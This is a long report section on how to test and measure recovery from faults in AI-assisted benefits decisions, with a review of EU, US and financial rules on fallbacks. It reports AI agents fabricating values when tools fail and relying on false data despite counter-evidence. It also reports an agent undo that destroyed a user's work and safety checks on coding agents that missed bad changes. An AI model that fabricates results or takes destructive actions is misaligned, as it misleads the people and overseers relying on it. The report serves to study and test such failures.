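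## Measuring recovery and judging the test evidence

Tests of flags, fallbacks and referrals produce counts, and what the benefits office can conclude from those counts depends on how it defines recovery, how many faults it injects, and whether the faults reached the system. The evidence here comes from benchmark tasks, software experiments and one engineering review, none of which measured recovery in real decisions about people.

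### What to count

Suppose the office makes the income table stale at 2 a.m. in a copy of its system, then runs 950 automated claims with known answers through the copy during the working day. Without any response, 38 decisions would be wrong. The alarm sounds at noon, when the system has decided half of the claims and made 19 errors. The office then holds the 30 remaining claims where the payslip contradicts the table and issues decisions on the other 445. Holding the 30 claims prevents 15 errors, but four of the 445 decisions are wrong. The next night's update repairs the table, and over the following 30 days the office finds and corrects 18 of the 23 wrong decisions.

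| Measure | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injected faults that raise an alarm | 1 of 1 |
| Detection time | Time from the start of the fault to the alarm | 10 hours |
| Correct responses | Share of affected claims still open at the alarm that get the right response | 15 of 19 |
| Time to recovery | Time until new decisions are right and old errors are corrected | 24 hours for new decisions; over 30 days for old ones |
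| Cases affected | Claims decided wrongly or delayed | 53 |
| Wrong decisions released | Wrong decisions that take effect | 23 |
| Unnecessary stops | Held claims that the system would have decided correctly | 15 |
| Decisions later corrected | Share of released errors that the office puts right | 18 of 23 |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of AI systems that write software, argues that engineers should measure recovery rather than infer it from a design diagram. A recovery time means little unless the tester states which events start and stop the clock. The time from a crash to a restart, for example, measures only how quickly the software restarts. The office could truthfully report a recovery time of 24 hours even if five claimants still had the wrong amount.

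Jarmak also recommends injecting several faults into one continuing run and reporting each recovery separately, because an average can hide that a system gets worse each time. The three-day scanner fault described earlier left a backlog of 960 claims. Five working days after the repair, 810 would remain, so an identical second fault then would raise the backlog to 1,770.

### What a single pass rate hides

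Suppose a system detects 90% of faults, gives 80% of those the right response, and completes 90% of those responses:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

Of 1,000 faults, the system misses 100, responds wrongly to 180 and fails to complete the response to 72. Choosing the response is the weakest step. A system that detected 65% of faults and handled those correctly would have about the same pass rate, but it would need better monitors.

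Each rate also needs a stated denominator. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports how often a hardware fault caused a given error across all faulty runs, then how often the agent recovered in the runs with that error. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, malformed tool calls appeared in 11.0% of faulty runs, and the agent recovered in 24.4% of those runs. Outputs with no valid action appeared in 11.3% of faulty runs, and the agent recovered in none of them. That zero partly reflects the benchmark's rules, which end a run when the agent makes no progress, whereas a live system might ask the model again.

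A pass rate also treats every failure alike. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. They graded each answer as correct, fabricated (stating wrong or unsupported values) or an honest failure (reporting that the data were unavailable, or giving no result). These are some of the results from 2,100 runs:

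| Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, all faults | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all faults | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| All agents, incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| All agents, access denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The two models have similar pass rates, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. Denied access has a far lower pass rate than incomplete data but may do less harm. If a fabrication does 50 units of harm and an honest failure does 4, denied access does about 1,080 units of harm per 100 runs and incomplete data does about 2,000.

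Simple grades are also more reliable. Two language-model judges agreed on 94% of these grades, but on only 67% of runs when they classified the agent's behaviour, for example as looping or drifting from the task.

### Weighting faults by how often they occur

Recovery coverage combines the results for different faults:

C = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of faults in use that belong to class i, and cᵢ is the system's recovery rate for that class. Suppose a system recovers from 95% of loud faults and 30% of silent ones. With equal weights, its coverage is 62.5%. If 80% of the faults in use are silent, coverage is

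0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43

The choice of incident records can therefore change the result even if the system stays the same. Wrong or malformed content made up 19.1% of the public fault reports about tool servers, which would give coverage of 83%. Silent faults made up 51% of the incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability*, which would give 62%. An office unsure of its weights should publish the rate for each class along with the total.

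Coverage still doesn't measure severity. *FastFI* (2026), a study of fault injection in web services, measures how many known combinations of faults still cause a failure after engineers strengthen the software. It acknowledges that this measure ignores frequency, severity and the effect on users, so fixing rare faults can improve the figure without much practical benefit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most AI agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which makes an average especially misleading.

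The office could also calculate the expected harm per fault, where hᵢ is the harm from an unrecovered fault of class i:

H = Σ wᵢ(1 − cᵢ)hᵢ

Suppose an unrecovered loud fault delays 50 claims, causing 200 units of harm, and an unrecovered silent fault leads to 38 wrong decisions, causing 1,900 units. If 80% of faults are loud, coverage is 82%. The expected harm per fault is 8 units from loud faults and 266 from silent ones, so silent faults cause 97% of the harm.

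### How many trials are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. The office therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that a system fails to recover from at most 1% of stale tables. After one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim requires roughly 475 trials.

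The rule applies to each class of fault separately. If 300 successful trials are split evenly among six classes, each class has 50 trials and a limit of about 6%. Testing all six to the 1% standard takes 1,800 trials.

The trials must also be independent, because repeating an identical test on unchanged software adds almost no evidence. If the office puts 300 claims through one stale table, it has tested its freshness check only once, since the alarm sounds for the whole table or not at all. It would need to vary the age of the table, the missing rows and the time of day.

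The office doesn't have to test every class equally. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for injecting faults into neural networks, allots injections according to how often a group of values occurs and how risky it is. It sets the total number of injections from the confidence and margin of error the tester wants. For example, estimating a recovery rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 trials. The office could run more of its trials on silent faults, where failures are more common and more harmful.

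### Faults in the test itself

Some injected faults never take effect, and counting those runs as recoveries would inflate the score. In 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault that truncates data fired but changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. In Kraishan's experiment, missing tools took effect in only 71% of their trials and renamed parameters in only 74%.

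Testers also should not remove every run without visible symptoms, because in a recovery test a fault that the system repairs by itself is a success. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing cloud systems, checks that each injected fault has an observable effect, since the cloud software may repair the fault by itself. It rejects cases that still fail this check after three corrections. That makes sense for a diagnosis test, which needs something to diagnose. In a recovery test, testers should record separately whether the fault reached the system and whether it caused any symptoms.

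Agents' results vary from run to run even without a fault, as Kraishan's repeated fault-free runs showed. Jarmak cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks in which single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one of Jarmak's own experiments, one configuration led another by 0.054 after a single run of each. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and could have been due to chance. A three-point drop in success rate after a fault is injected may therefore be ordinary variation, so testers need repeated runs both with and without the fault.

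**Errors in the test software.** A bug can make recovery look impossible, as in the VAT study where the agent never received its task. It can also make recovery look too easy, as when an injector's preset odds decide whether a retry works. Kaynar and colleagues set those odds at one half for each retry of a temporary fault. Jarmak warns against test software that gives the recovering system information it would not have in use, such as whether a payment went through before a crash. One safeguard is to test a version that should fail. If the benefits office turns off all its recovery mechanisms and the stale table still produces no wrong letters, something is wrong with the test.

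A monitor performs better when its designers know which faults to expect, as Panthi and Abdelfattah found with theirs. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. A revised version, which used code to compare answers with the tools' outputs, raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. They measured this on the same tasks and types of fault that had revealed how the agents failed, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar faults. The office should have one team build the monitors and another choose the faults.

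### Retries that cannot see the score

Testers often rerun a trial because a connection dropped or an answer arrived garbled. This becomes a problem if they can see which trials failed. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being right on each independent attempt. If testers rerun only its wrong answers, once each, the score rises to

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91

Retrying answers because they are wrong can raise the score without improving the system. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents this. The software that decides on retries receives a reduced record of each response to a problem, without the score, the grader's output or the correct answer. The record still shows whether a response was empty, malformed or lost in transit. A wrong answer in the right format never qualifies for a retry, because the record doesn't distinguish it from a right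 one.

The protocol also keeps every first failure in the main score. It separately reports results recovered after a lost connection, and it counts a retry after a malformed answer only as additional evidence about reliability.

Stenstrom and colleagues applied the protocol to 11 AI systems on 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They recorded 138 first-attempt failures. Leaving failed responses out of the calculation would have moved GPT-5.6 Luna from fifth place to first. In a benefits office, a system that gives good answers but sometimes fails to respond still leaves people waiting.

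The test software could repeat a request up to three times before recording a failure, and for 10 of the 11 systems it did not count successful repeats. For the other system, it recorded two successful repeats but not which tasks they occurred on, and they could have changed the score by as much as 2.86 points. A recovery test should log every attempt, including automatic repeats.

The researchers work for Iterate.ai, which sells business AI systems, but they tested none of its products. They kept the tasks private and ran each configuration once. These limits reduce confidence in the rankings more than in the protocol, because other testers can use the protocol without trusting the scores.

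### Whether the system saw the evidence

Suppose a test finds that a system relied on a false earnings figure in 72% of runs. If the system never opened the payslip that contradicted it, the result doesn't show that the system ignores contrary evidence, because it hadn't seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem under the name "evidential validity".

The researchers say an agent adopts a fault when it treats the false value as true in a message or action. Checking the value doesn't count as adopting it. Valid counterevidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false one, concern the same record, and be unaffected by the fault. It must also be enough to contradict the false value using only what the agent knows. They then compare the time this evidence reached the agent with the time the agent first used the affected fact.

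SSCBench contains 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, based on simulated retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers included a case only after showing that an agent could see the counterevidence through ordinary steps before using the fact. They tested five models in 1,191 runs with faults, using only tasks that the model had already solved without a fault. The fault took effect in 1,189 of those runs.

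The main analysis uses one run for each combination of model and case:

| Injected fault | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after | No evidence | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type changed | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong option shown for an ordered item | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
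| Flight change reported but not made | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

In the date and payment cases, the same response contained the false value and the evidence against it. The item cases required a match with a product record, and their adoption figure excludes control cases. In the flight-change cases, the agent had to read the reservation again after the airline's system reported success.

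Agents adopted the false flight change in 72% of runs, which measures how far the fault spread. They adopted it in all 84 runs where the evidence came too late or never, as expected, since nothing had contradicted the report. In the 57 runs with timely evidence, they adopted it 17 times, or 30%, which measures how often they relied on it despite the evidence.

The models also failed for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the false flight change in all 30 runs and never saw the evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 runs and adopted the fault once. The adoption rate alone can't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have used the evidence properly.

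When He and colleagues removed an interface cue to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to zero in 115 paired runs, and the number that adopted the fault rose from 76 to 115. The benefits office might likewise prevent more errors by requiring the system to open the payslip before calculating than by replacing the model. The researchers caution, however, that their comparison of runs with and without timely evidence is descriptive, because the agent's behaviour determined when the evidence arrived.

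SSCBench also distinguishes between preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the damage. By the end, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report in 26 of the 27 runs where evidence about the flight arrived late, but still endorsed it in 14 of the 17 runs where it had adopted the report despite timely evidence. An agent that stops endorsing the report may already have told the customer that the flight had changed. To confirm that the damage was repaired, the tester has to check the reservation and what the customer was told, just as the benefits office has to check the payment and the letter.

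Automated judges had trouble with these distinctions. The researchers compared several judges' labels with human labels on 120 faulty runs. One language-model judge, which received a description of the injected fault, identified adoption fairly well but found the exact step where it began in only 49% of cases. It wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs it judged where the agent had not adopted the injected fault, compared with 5 of 32 runs with no fault. It seems to have treated the presence of a fault as evidence that the agent had relied on it.

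### From benchmarks to decisions about people

Some general patterns probably carry over from benchmarks to real decisions. For example, silent faults are harder to handle than loud ones in both experiments and incident records from live systems, and for the same reason.

The exact rates are much less likely to carry over. *RCAEval* (2024), a benchmark for finding the causes of software failures, cites its researchers' earlier work, in which performance on synthetic data often did not reflect performance on real systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that agent rankings can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software that runs them and the judge.

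Even a model's test result may not apply when another provider hosts it. Stenstrom and colleagues tested one model on three hosting services and got scores of 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. The lowest-scoring service accepted only four images per request, although some tasks needed 13. They tested each service only once, so the gaps are imprecise, but clearly an office should test the service it will use.

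Benchmarks can make recovery too easy. In Kraishan's experiment, the median fault occurred at the third step and later calls worked normally, so the agent had time and working tools to recover. Kaynar and colleagues gave every task an alternative route to the answer. A real claim may have no such route, for example if it was submitted without a payslip.

Benchmarks can also make recovery look harder than it is, because most leave out people. A benefits reviewer can phone an employer, and a claimant can object to a wrong figure. A benchmark that omits them may count a failure that the office would have corrected. But it also omits reviewers who approve wrong recommendations.

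Establishing the correct answer is also difficult. A benchmark can check the final state of a database immediately, but a benefits office may learn of an error only if the claimant appeals. Suppose 100 past decisions were wrong and 20 claimants appealed successfully. If the office uses its records as the answer key, a system that repeats the other 80 errors will get full marks for them. To avoid this, experienced staff should decide a random sample of old claims again from the original documents, without seeing the earlier decisions.

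The office would get better evidence from injecting faults into a copy of its own system than from any published benchmark, but only about the conditions it tested. Jarmak describes a trial in which an agent system passed all 13 checks after a crash, and stresses that the result covers only one crash at one point in one configuration. The office should record the software versions, settings, workload and faults with every result, and repeat the test when any of them changes. More runs cannot make up for unrepresentative claims, so a test that uses only employees' claims gives no evidence about self-employed people's claims, however many it includes.

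Real faults provide a further check on the test results. If the tests predict that the office will detect a stale table within ten hours, but the next real one goes unnoticed for four days, the injected faults were probably too easy to detect. The office should add the real fault to its fault model and recalculate its recovery coverage.

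## What current rules require on fallback and recovery testing

A rule can require an organisation to have a fallback, to test it, or to show the test result before deployment. A benefits office that has written payslip rules but never run them has an untested fallback. If it first runs them a year after launch, it has a tested fallback but had no test result to show before deployment. None of the binding laws discussed here explicitly requires fault injection for AI-assisted decisions. The evidence consists of legal texts, standards and proposals, so it covers what organisations should do, which may differ from what they do.

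### Resilience and stopping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It puts most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which develops the system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. Its high-risk list includes systems used for credit scoring, recruitment and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

Under Article 15(4), a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, may provide this robustness. The provider can therefore choose another method. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) marks the article's sentence about backups as "Not Legally Binding".

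It is unclear how much resilience Article 15 of the EU AI Act demands, because Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that this means as resilient as possible. However, the Act also takes account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and it accepts some remaining risk.

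Nolte and colleagues also argue that providers must assess each component and derive the whole system's performance from the results. This would be a weak way to assess recovery unless the provider also tested how the components fail together. In the UK flight-planning failure, the main system and its backup could easily have passed separate tests, because both failed on the same rare flight plan.

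Recital 75 of the AI Act gives one example of a technical solution, a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. The recital doesn't mention testing the mechanism. Recitals explain a law and are not strictly binding, although EU courts give them considerable weight.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to override its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. It does not require a second executor to take over after the halt.

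### Testing and documentation under the Act

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before they place it on the market or put it into service, using metrics and thresholds they set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 15. The most natural reading is that providers must test both the stop procedure and the resilience to faults in some way.

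However, Article 9 does not list the faults a test must include, so the provider chooses them. It could inject a few timeouts, watch the system retry successfully and record a pass without ever giving it a stale income table. An authority might later find that choice too narrow.

Providers must also prepare technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports, before the system goes into use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that only certain systems need an assessment by an outside body. The provider of a benefits system assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve a recovery test before the system starts deciding claims. Authorities can ask for the documents.

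As the deployer, the office has its own duties. Before first use, a public body must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, describe what it will do if the risks materialise, and notify the authority of the results. It doesn't have to rehearse this response. If the office later has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider. These duties don't expressly require it to find and correct decisions it has already issued, although other law may.

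A tester also needs to know how the system can fail. If the office changes a purchased system so much that the office legally becomes the provider, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original provider to tell the office about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk use in advance.

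Suppliers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have to share less. According to Punzi and colleagues, these suppliers must give only high-level information to companies that build on their models, while more detailed documentation goes to authorities. A company building a benefits system might have to negotiate for details it needs for its fault model.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

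The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. For some of those products, the European Commission can limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 if other EU law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The benefits office can't use this exception, because its system is not such a product.

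Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into methods. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. A year later, *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, was still a draft open for comment and carried a warning that it "is not a European Standard".

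The draft has clauses on test plans, testing in real conditions and verifying risk controls. It defines verification as confirmation through objective evidence, which may come from a test, an inspection or a review of documents. By that definition alone, a provider could verify a fallback by reading its design. The draft also requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so the benefits office would not find a limit on wrong decisions in it.

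### United States guidance

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which federal agencies must follow. It requires strict practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum would often apply to a federal benefits agency, but it would not by itself bind a state office.

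Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks. Where practicable, they must also ensure it has an appropriate fail-safe. The memorandum does not expressly require them to test the fail-safe, so an agency could measure accuracy on ordinary cases without ever triggering it. If an agency can't see a vendor's code or data, it may test the service by sending queries and checking the outputs. This could reveal wrong answers, but the tester may be unable to break an internal component such as the vendor's search index.

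The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary official guidance, but it asks for more on this point. It calls for evidence that a system to be deployed "can fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond its knowledge limits, and for organisations to assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. It lets organisations choose which test to use.

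### Finance and the problem of wrong decisions without downtime

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It is binding and requires firms to have recovery plans and to test them at least once a year and after substantial changes to systems that support critical or important functions. For all but the smallest firms, the tests must include switching from the main infrastructure to backup capacity. DORA also requires checks on the integrity of data after recovery. It doesn't generally require a firm to show an authority a successful recovery test before deploying a new system.

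EU trading rules go further. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls kill functionality. Before deployment, the firm's testing methods must ensure that the algorithm works in stressed markets and that the firm can switch it off if necessary. Companion rules for trading venues require firms to certify to the venue beforehand that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly trading, and to explain how, though the venue doesn't necessarily see a separate test of the kill function.

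A kill function suits trading because cancelling an order usually does less harm than letting a faulty algorithm continue. It suits the benefits office less well, because stopping the system also harms people. There, it would need to preserve each claim and provide a way to pay urgent cases.

Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that financial resilience rules focus too heavily on downtime. UK firms must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to an important service that they can accept, and stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. A credit model can keep producing decisions on time while their quality declines, for example after the lender moves into a new market. If the lender sets its tolerance only in hours of downtime, it records no breach.

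Shelby proposes tolerances for correctness as well. Suppose the benefits office decides that a fault may cause at most ten wrong automated decisions. The stale table causes 38 in an eight-hour day, or 4.75 an hour, so the office has

10 ÷ 4.75 ≈ 2.1 hours

to detect the fault and respond. In the earlier example, the alarm sounded at noon, after 19 wrong decisions. The office would have breached this tolerance without a minute of downtime. The calculation assumes that errors arrive evenly, and in practice the office could only estimate them from test claims or samples.

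The proposal may need less new law than it appears to. Shelby describes an impact tolerance as covering the "duration or extent" of disruption, and a number of wrong decisions could plausibly count as an extent. Measurement is the harder problem, because an office that cannot detect wrong decisions cannot know when it has passed the limit.

Shelby also argues that a fallback counts as a control only if it has the resources to work. For human review, this means that the firm keeps enough staff, and that they can still do the work without the AI and practise doing so. By this standard, the benefits office could not list its reviewers as a full fallback for 950 claims a day, because they have room for only 30 more. This is one researcher's proposal, and its worked examples are invented.

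### Fault injection in road vehicles

Car makers already use fault injection routinely. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, ranks safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. The standard recommends fault injection for several kinds of test and highly recommends it at ASIL D. A maker that uses a different method must justify the choice.

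In such a test, an engineer might corrupt a sensor signal and check whether the car detects the fault and reaches a safe state in time. Before releasing the design for production, the maker collects the results in a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. ISO 26262 is a standard, not a law, but it covers all three duties for faults within its scope.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, which are only some of the benefits office's problems. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough. A failed copying job resembles a malfunction, while a model that misreads an unusual payslip because its training data included few like it resembles a hazard under ISO 21448. A recovery test for decisions about people would need to include both.

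### Proposals that ask for evidence of recovery

Among the AI documents, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a recovery test. This voluntary catalogue for developers and auditors, from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the University of Bonn, matches each type of fault with a response that either keeps basic functions going or moves the system to a safe state. The developer then deliberately triggers the detection mechanisms and documents whether the responses work.

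The tests must also cover cases in which the system first tries to keep going and then has to stop. At the benefits office, the tester could break the income table and then the scanner, so that the payslip rules fail too. For applications with a high need for protection, the catalogue calls for a stop function that overrides all other functions and stays active until someone explicitly resets it. The system would then not restart automatically just because one check passes.

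Before operation, the installed system must be tested with every malfunction trigger that the developer has identified as relevant. This is fault injection, though the catalogue does not call it that. The main weakness is that the developer decides which triggers are relevant, so the test will miss a stale table if the developer never thought of one. The catalogue's safety tests also concentrate on accidents and faults connected with the AI component and leave ordinary hardware faults to other standards. An office would have to extend them to cover wrong payments and failed copying jobs.

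Working with teams at a bank, Punzi and colleagues turned the AI Act's requirements into 488 proposed questions for providers of recruitment systems. The questions cover which classes of failure the provider has tested, how the running system detects them, who is responsible for repair times, whether backup resources can handle peak load, and what happens to applications processed before a stop. A test of the stop button alone would not cover those earlier decisions.

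The questions could expose an untested fallback, but providers set and justify their own thresholds. The researchers left empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it improves recovery.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes controlled fault injection in production-like environments as one way to verify Article 15. It describes the Act as mandating fallback mechanisms, although the Act's own wording is "may". For human fallback, it asks assessors to check that the system can transfer control to a person. That check would not show that transferring all 950 automated claims to the benefits office's reviewers would add 920 claims a day to their backlog.

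### Which duties each text contains

| Text and status | Have a fallback | Test it | Show the result before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15: binding law, not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Stop procedure required; backup optional | Yes, in general terms | Provider documents tests; outside assessment only for some systems |
| AI Act, Recital 75: explanatory text, not strictly binding | Gives a fail-safe as an example | No | No |
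| CEN-CENELEC draft: draft standard | Covers risk controls in general | Verification may use tests or other evidence | Provider keeps test plans and other records |
| M-25-21: official guidance, binding on federal agencies | Fail-safe where practicable | System yes; fail-safe not expressly | Agency keeps records |
| NIST framework: official guidance, voluntary | Means to override or deactivate | Yes, method left open | Asks for evidence of safe failure |
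| DORA: binding law | Yes | Yes, at least yearly | Not generally |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules: binding law | Kill function | Yes, including the ability to switch off | Firm certifies tests against disorderly trading |
| ISO 26262: standard | Safety mechanisms where needed | Yes, with fault injection recommended | Safety case before production |
| Poretschkin and colleagues: proposal, voluntary catalogue | Yes | Yes, by triggering malfunctions | Yes, documented before operation |
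| Punzi and colleagues: proposal | Asks whether one exists | Asks which faults the provider tested | Evidence for the provider's own assessment |
| *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*: proposal | Checks for one | Includes fault injection | Evidence for an assessment |
| Shelby: proposal | Yes, with staff and resources | Yes, by regular exercises | No general duty proposed |

For a benefits office in the EU, the AI Act is the only binding text in this table that would apply, and its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. The GDPR's right to restrict disputed data already applies, but it does not require a recovery test. Until the law requires more, the office could write the test into its purchase contract. For example, it could refuse to accept the system until the supplier has injected a stale table into a copy of the system and shown what happened to every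 affected claim.

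## Arguments for and against requiring recovery tests before deployment

Current law leaves the choice of test faults largely to providers. The case for requiring a recovery test before a system starts deciding claims rests on five premises:

1. Faults will occur in use.
2. Accuracy tests do not exercise the recovery mechanisms.
3. Recovery mechanisms that nobody uses decay.
4. The people affected often cannot see the fault.
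5. Some decisions do harm that nobody can undo.

If all five hold, an office that skips the test will learn whether recovery works only when the first real fault occurs, and claimants will bear the consequences. The evidence comes from records of software failures, public bug reports and an audit of a real benefits programme. None of it compares systems that had to pass a recovery test with systems that did not, so nobody yet knows how much harm a requirement would prevent.

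### Faults in a real benefits programme

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2024, it piloted a way to find claimants who had moved abroad by matching its records with airline passenger data. The data had known flaws, such as including people who had cancelled their trips and missing the return of people who flew out but came home by ferry. Experienced staff therefore looked for evidence of a current UK job before HMRC contacted anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. Of the claimants HMRC then investigated, 61% were ineligible.

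The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the experienced staff were not available when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. The job check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process. The matching also unintentionally began to cover five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC did not notice at first because the match rate stayed about the same. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants while it investigated, and later confirmed that 59% of them, or about 14,000, were eligible. When it brought back a simpler job check, it reinstated 5,327 payments automatically.

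HMRC says that staff decided on each suspension without automated decision-making, so this is evidence about data matching rather than AI. Still, an unnoticed change in the data and a missing check could cause the same problem at the benefits office. The case shows that such faults can occur even after a successful pilot, but not how often they do.

### Recovery code that nobody had run

The best evidence that ordinary testing misses recovery mechanisms comes from outside AI. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly sampled, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of those, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly.

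Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures, which occurred in systems that had already gone through extensive testing. In 35%, the mistake was trivial. One error handler contained only a log message and a "TODO" comment, and the resulting failure took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, the code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have revealed the problem.

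The study provides much less evidence about silent faults. Nearly all of the catastrophic failures began with an error that the software had reported. Only one of the 44 failures that produced incorrect results counted as catastrophic, because the study defines that term by lost access and lost data. The sample also includes only failures, so it can't show how often error handling works.

Public reports of recovery in AI agents are also discouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed 50 agent harnesses and runtimes, the software that carries out a model's actions and keeps track of its work. It found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in real work. Of these, 19 described full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, while 10 were unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the work in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes did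 so in 1 of 15. In one case, the undo command removed the user's uncommitted work along with the agent's bad edit.

These counts are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the users' evidence came only from GitHub issues, where people mostly write when something breaks. Language models also did the initial classification, and a single researcher checked the final labels. The reports do show that a recovery mechanism can fail when someone needs it. The projects seldom publish measurements of their own recovery, so a buyer has little other evidence.

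### Decay, hidden harm and decisions that last

The claim that unused mechanisms decay has the least evidence. Most of its support comes from engineers' experience, and Yuan and colleagues left the relationship between bugs and the age of the code to future work. The claim is still plausible, since programmers could update the main system and forget the payslip rules.

Whether people can see a fault depends on how it affects them. HMRC's claimants noticed when their payments stopped, and a rise in their calls alerted HMRC by mid-October, although total complaints about Child Benefit did not increase. A claimant who receives slightly too little each month might never call. The premise is therefore more convincing for wrong amounts than for stopped payments. Even the claimants whose payments stopped could not have seen that the matching period had grown to five years.

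HMRC could repay the money it had withheld. By the end of December 2025, it had completed 93% of the enquiries into claimants it found eligible. But a late payment doesn't undo weeks without income, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that organisations classify each type of action before deployment as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, and demand more evidence and independent review for actions whose effects they can't easily repair. By that standard, the benefits office needs a stronger test before letting its system stop someone's payments than before letting it approve a small increase.

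### Objections and replies

Testers can include only faults that someone has imagined. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, measured the effect of this limit on checks that decide whether an AI coding agent may change a file. After some repairs, the checks stopped all 87 bad changes Zabolotnii had constructed, but they missed 35 of 79 written by another company's AI model that had not seen the checks. Correcting for errors in the test setup and for changes the checks were never meant to catch reduced the misses to 16 of 62. The cases were synthetic, but the result is a strong reason to let an outsider choose some of the faults.

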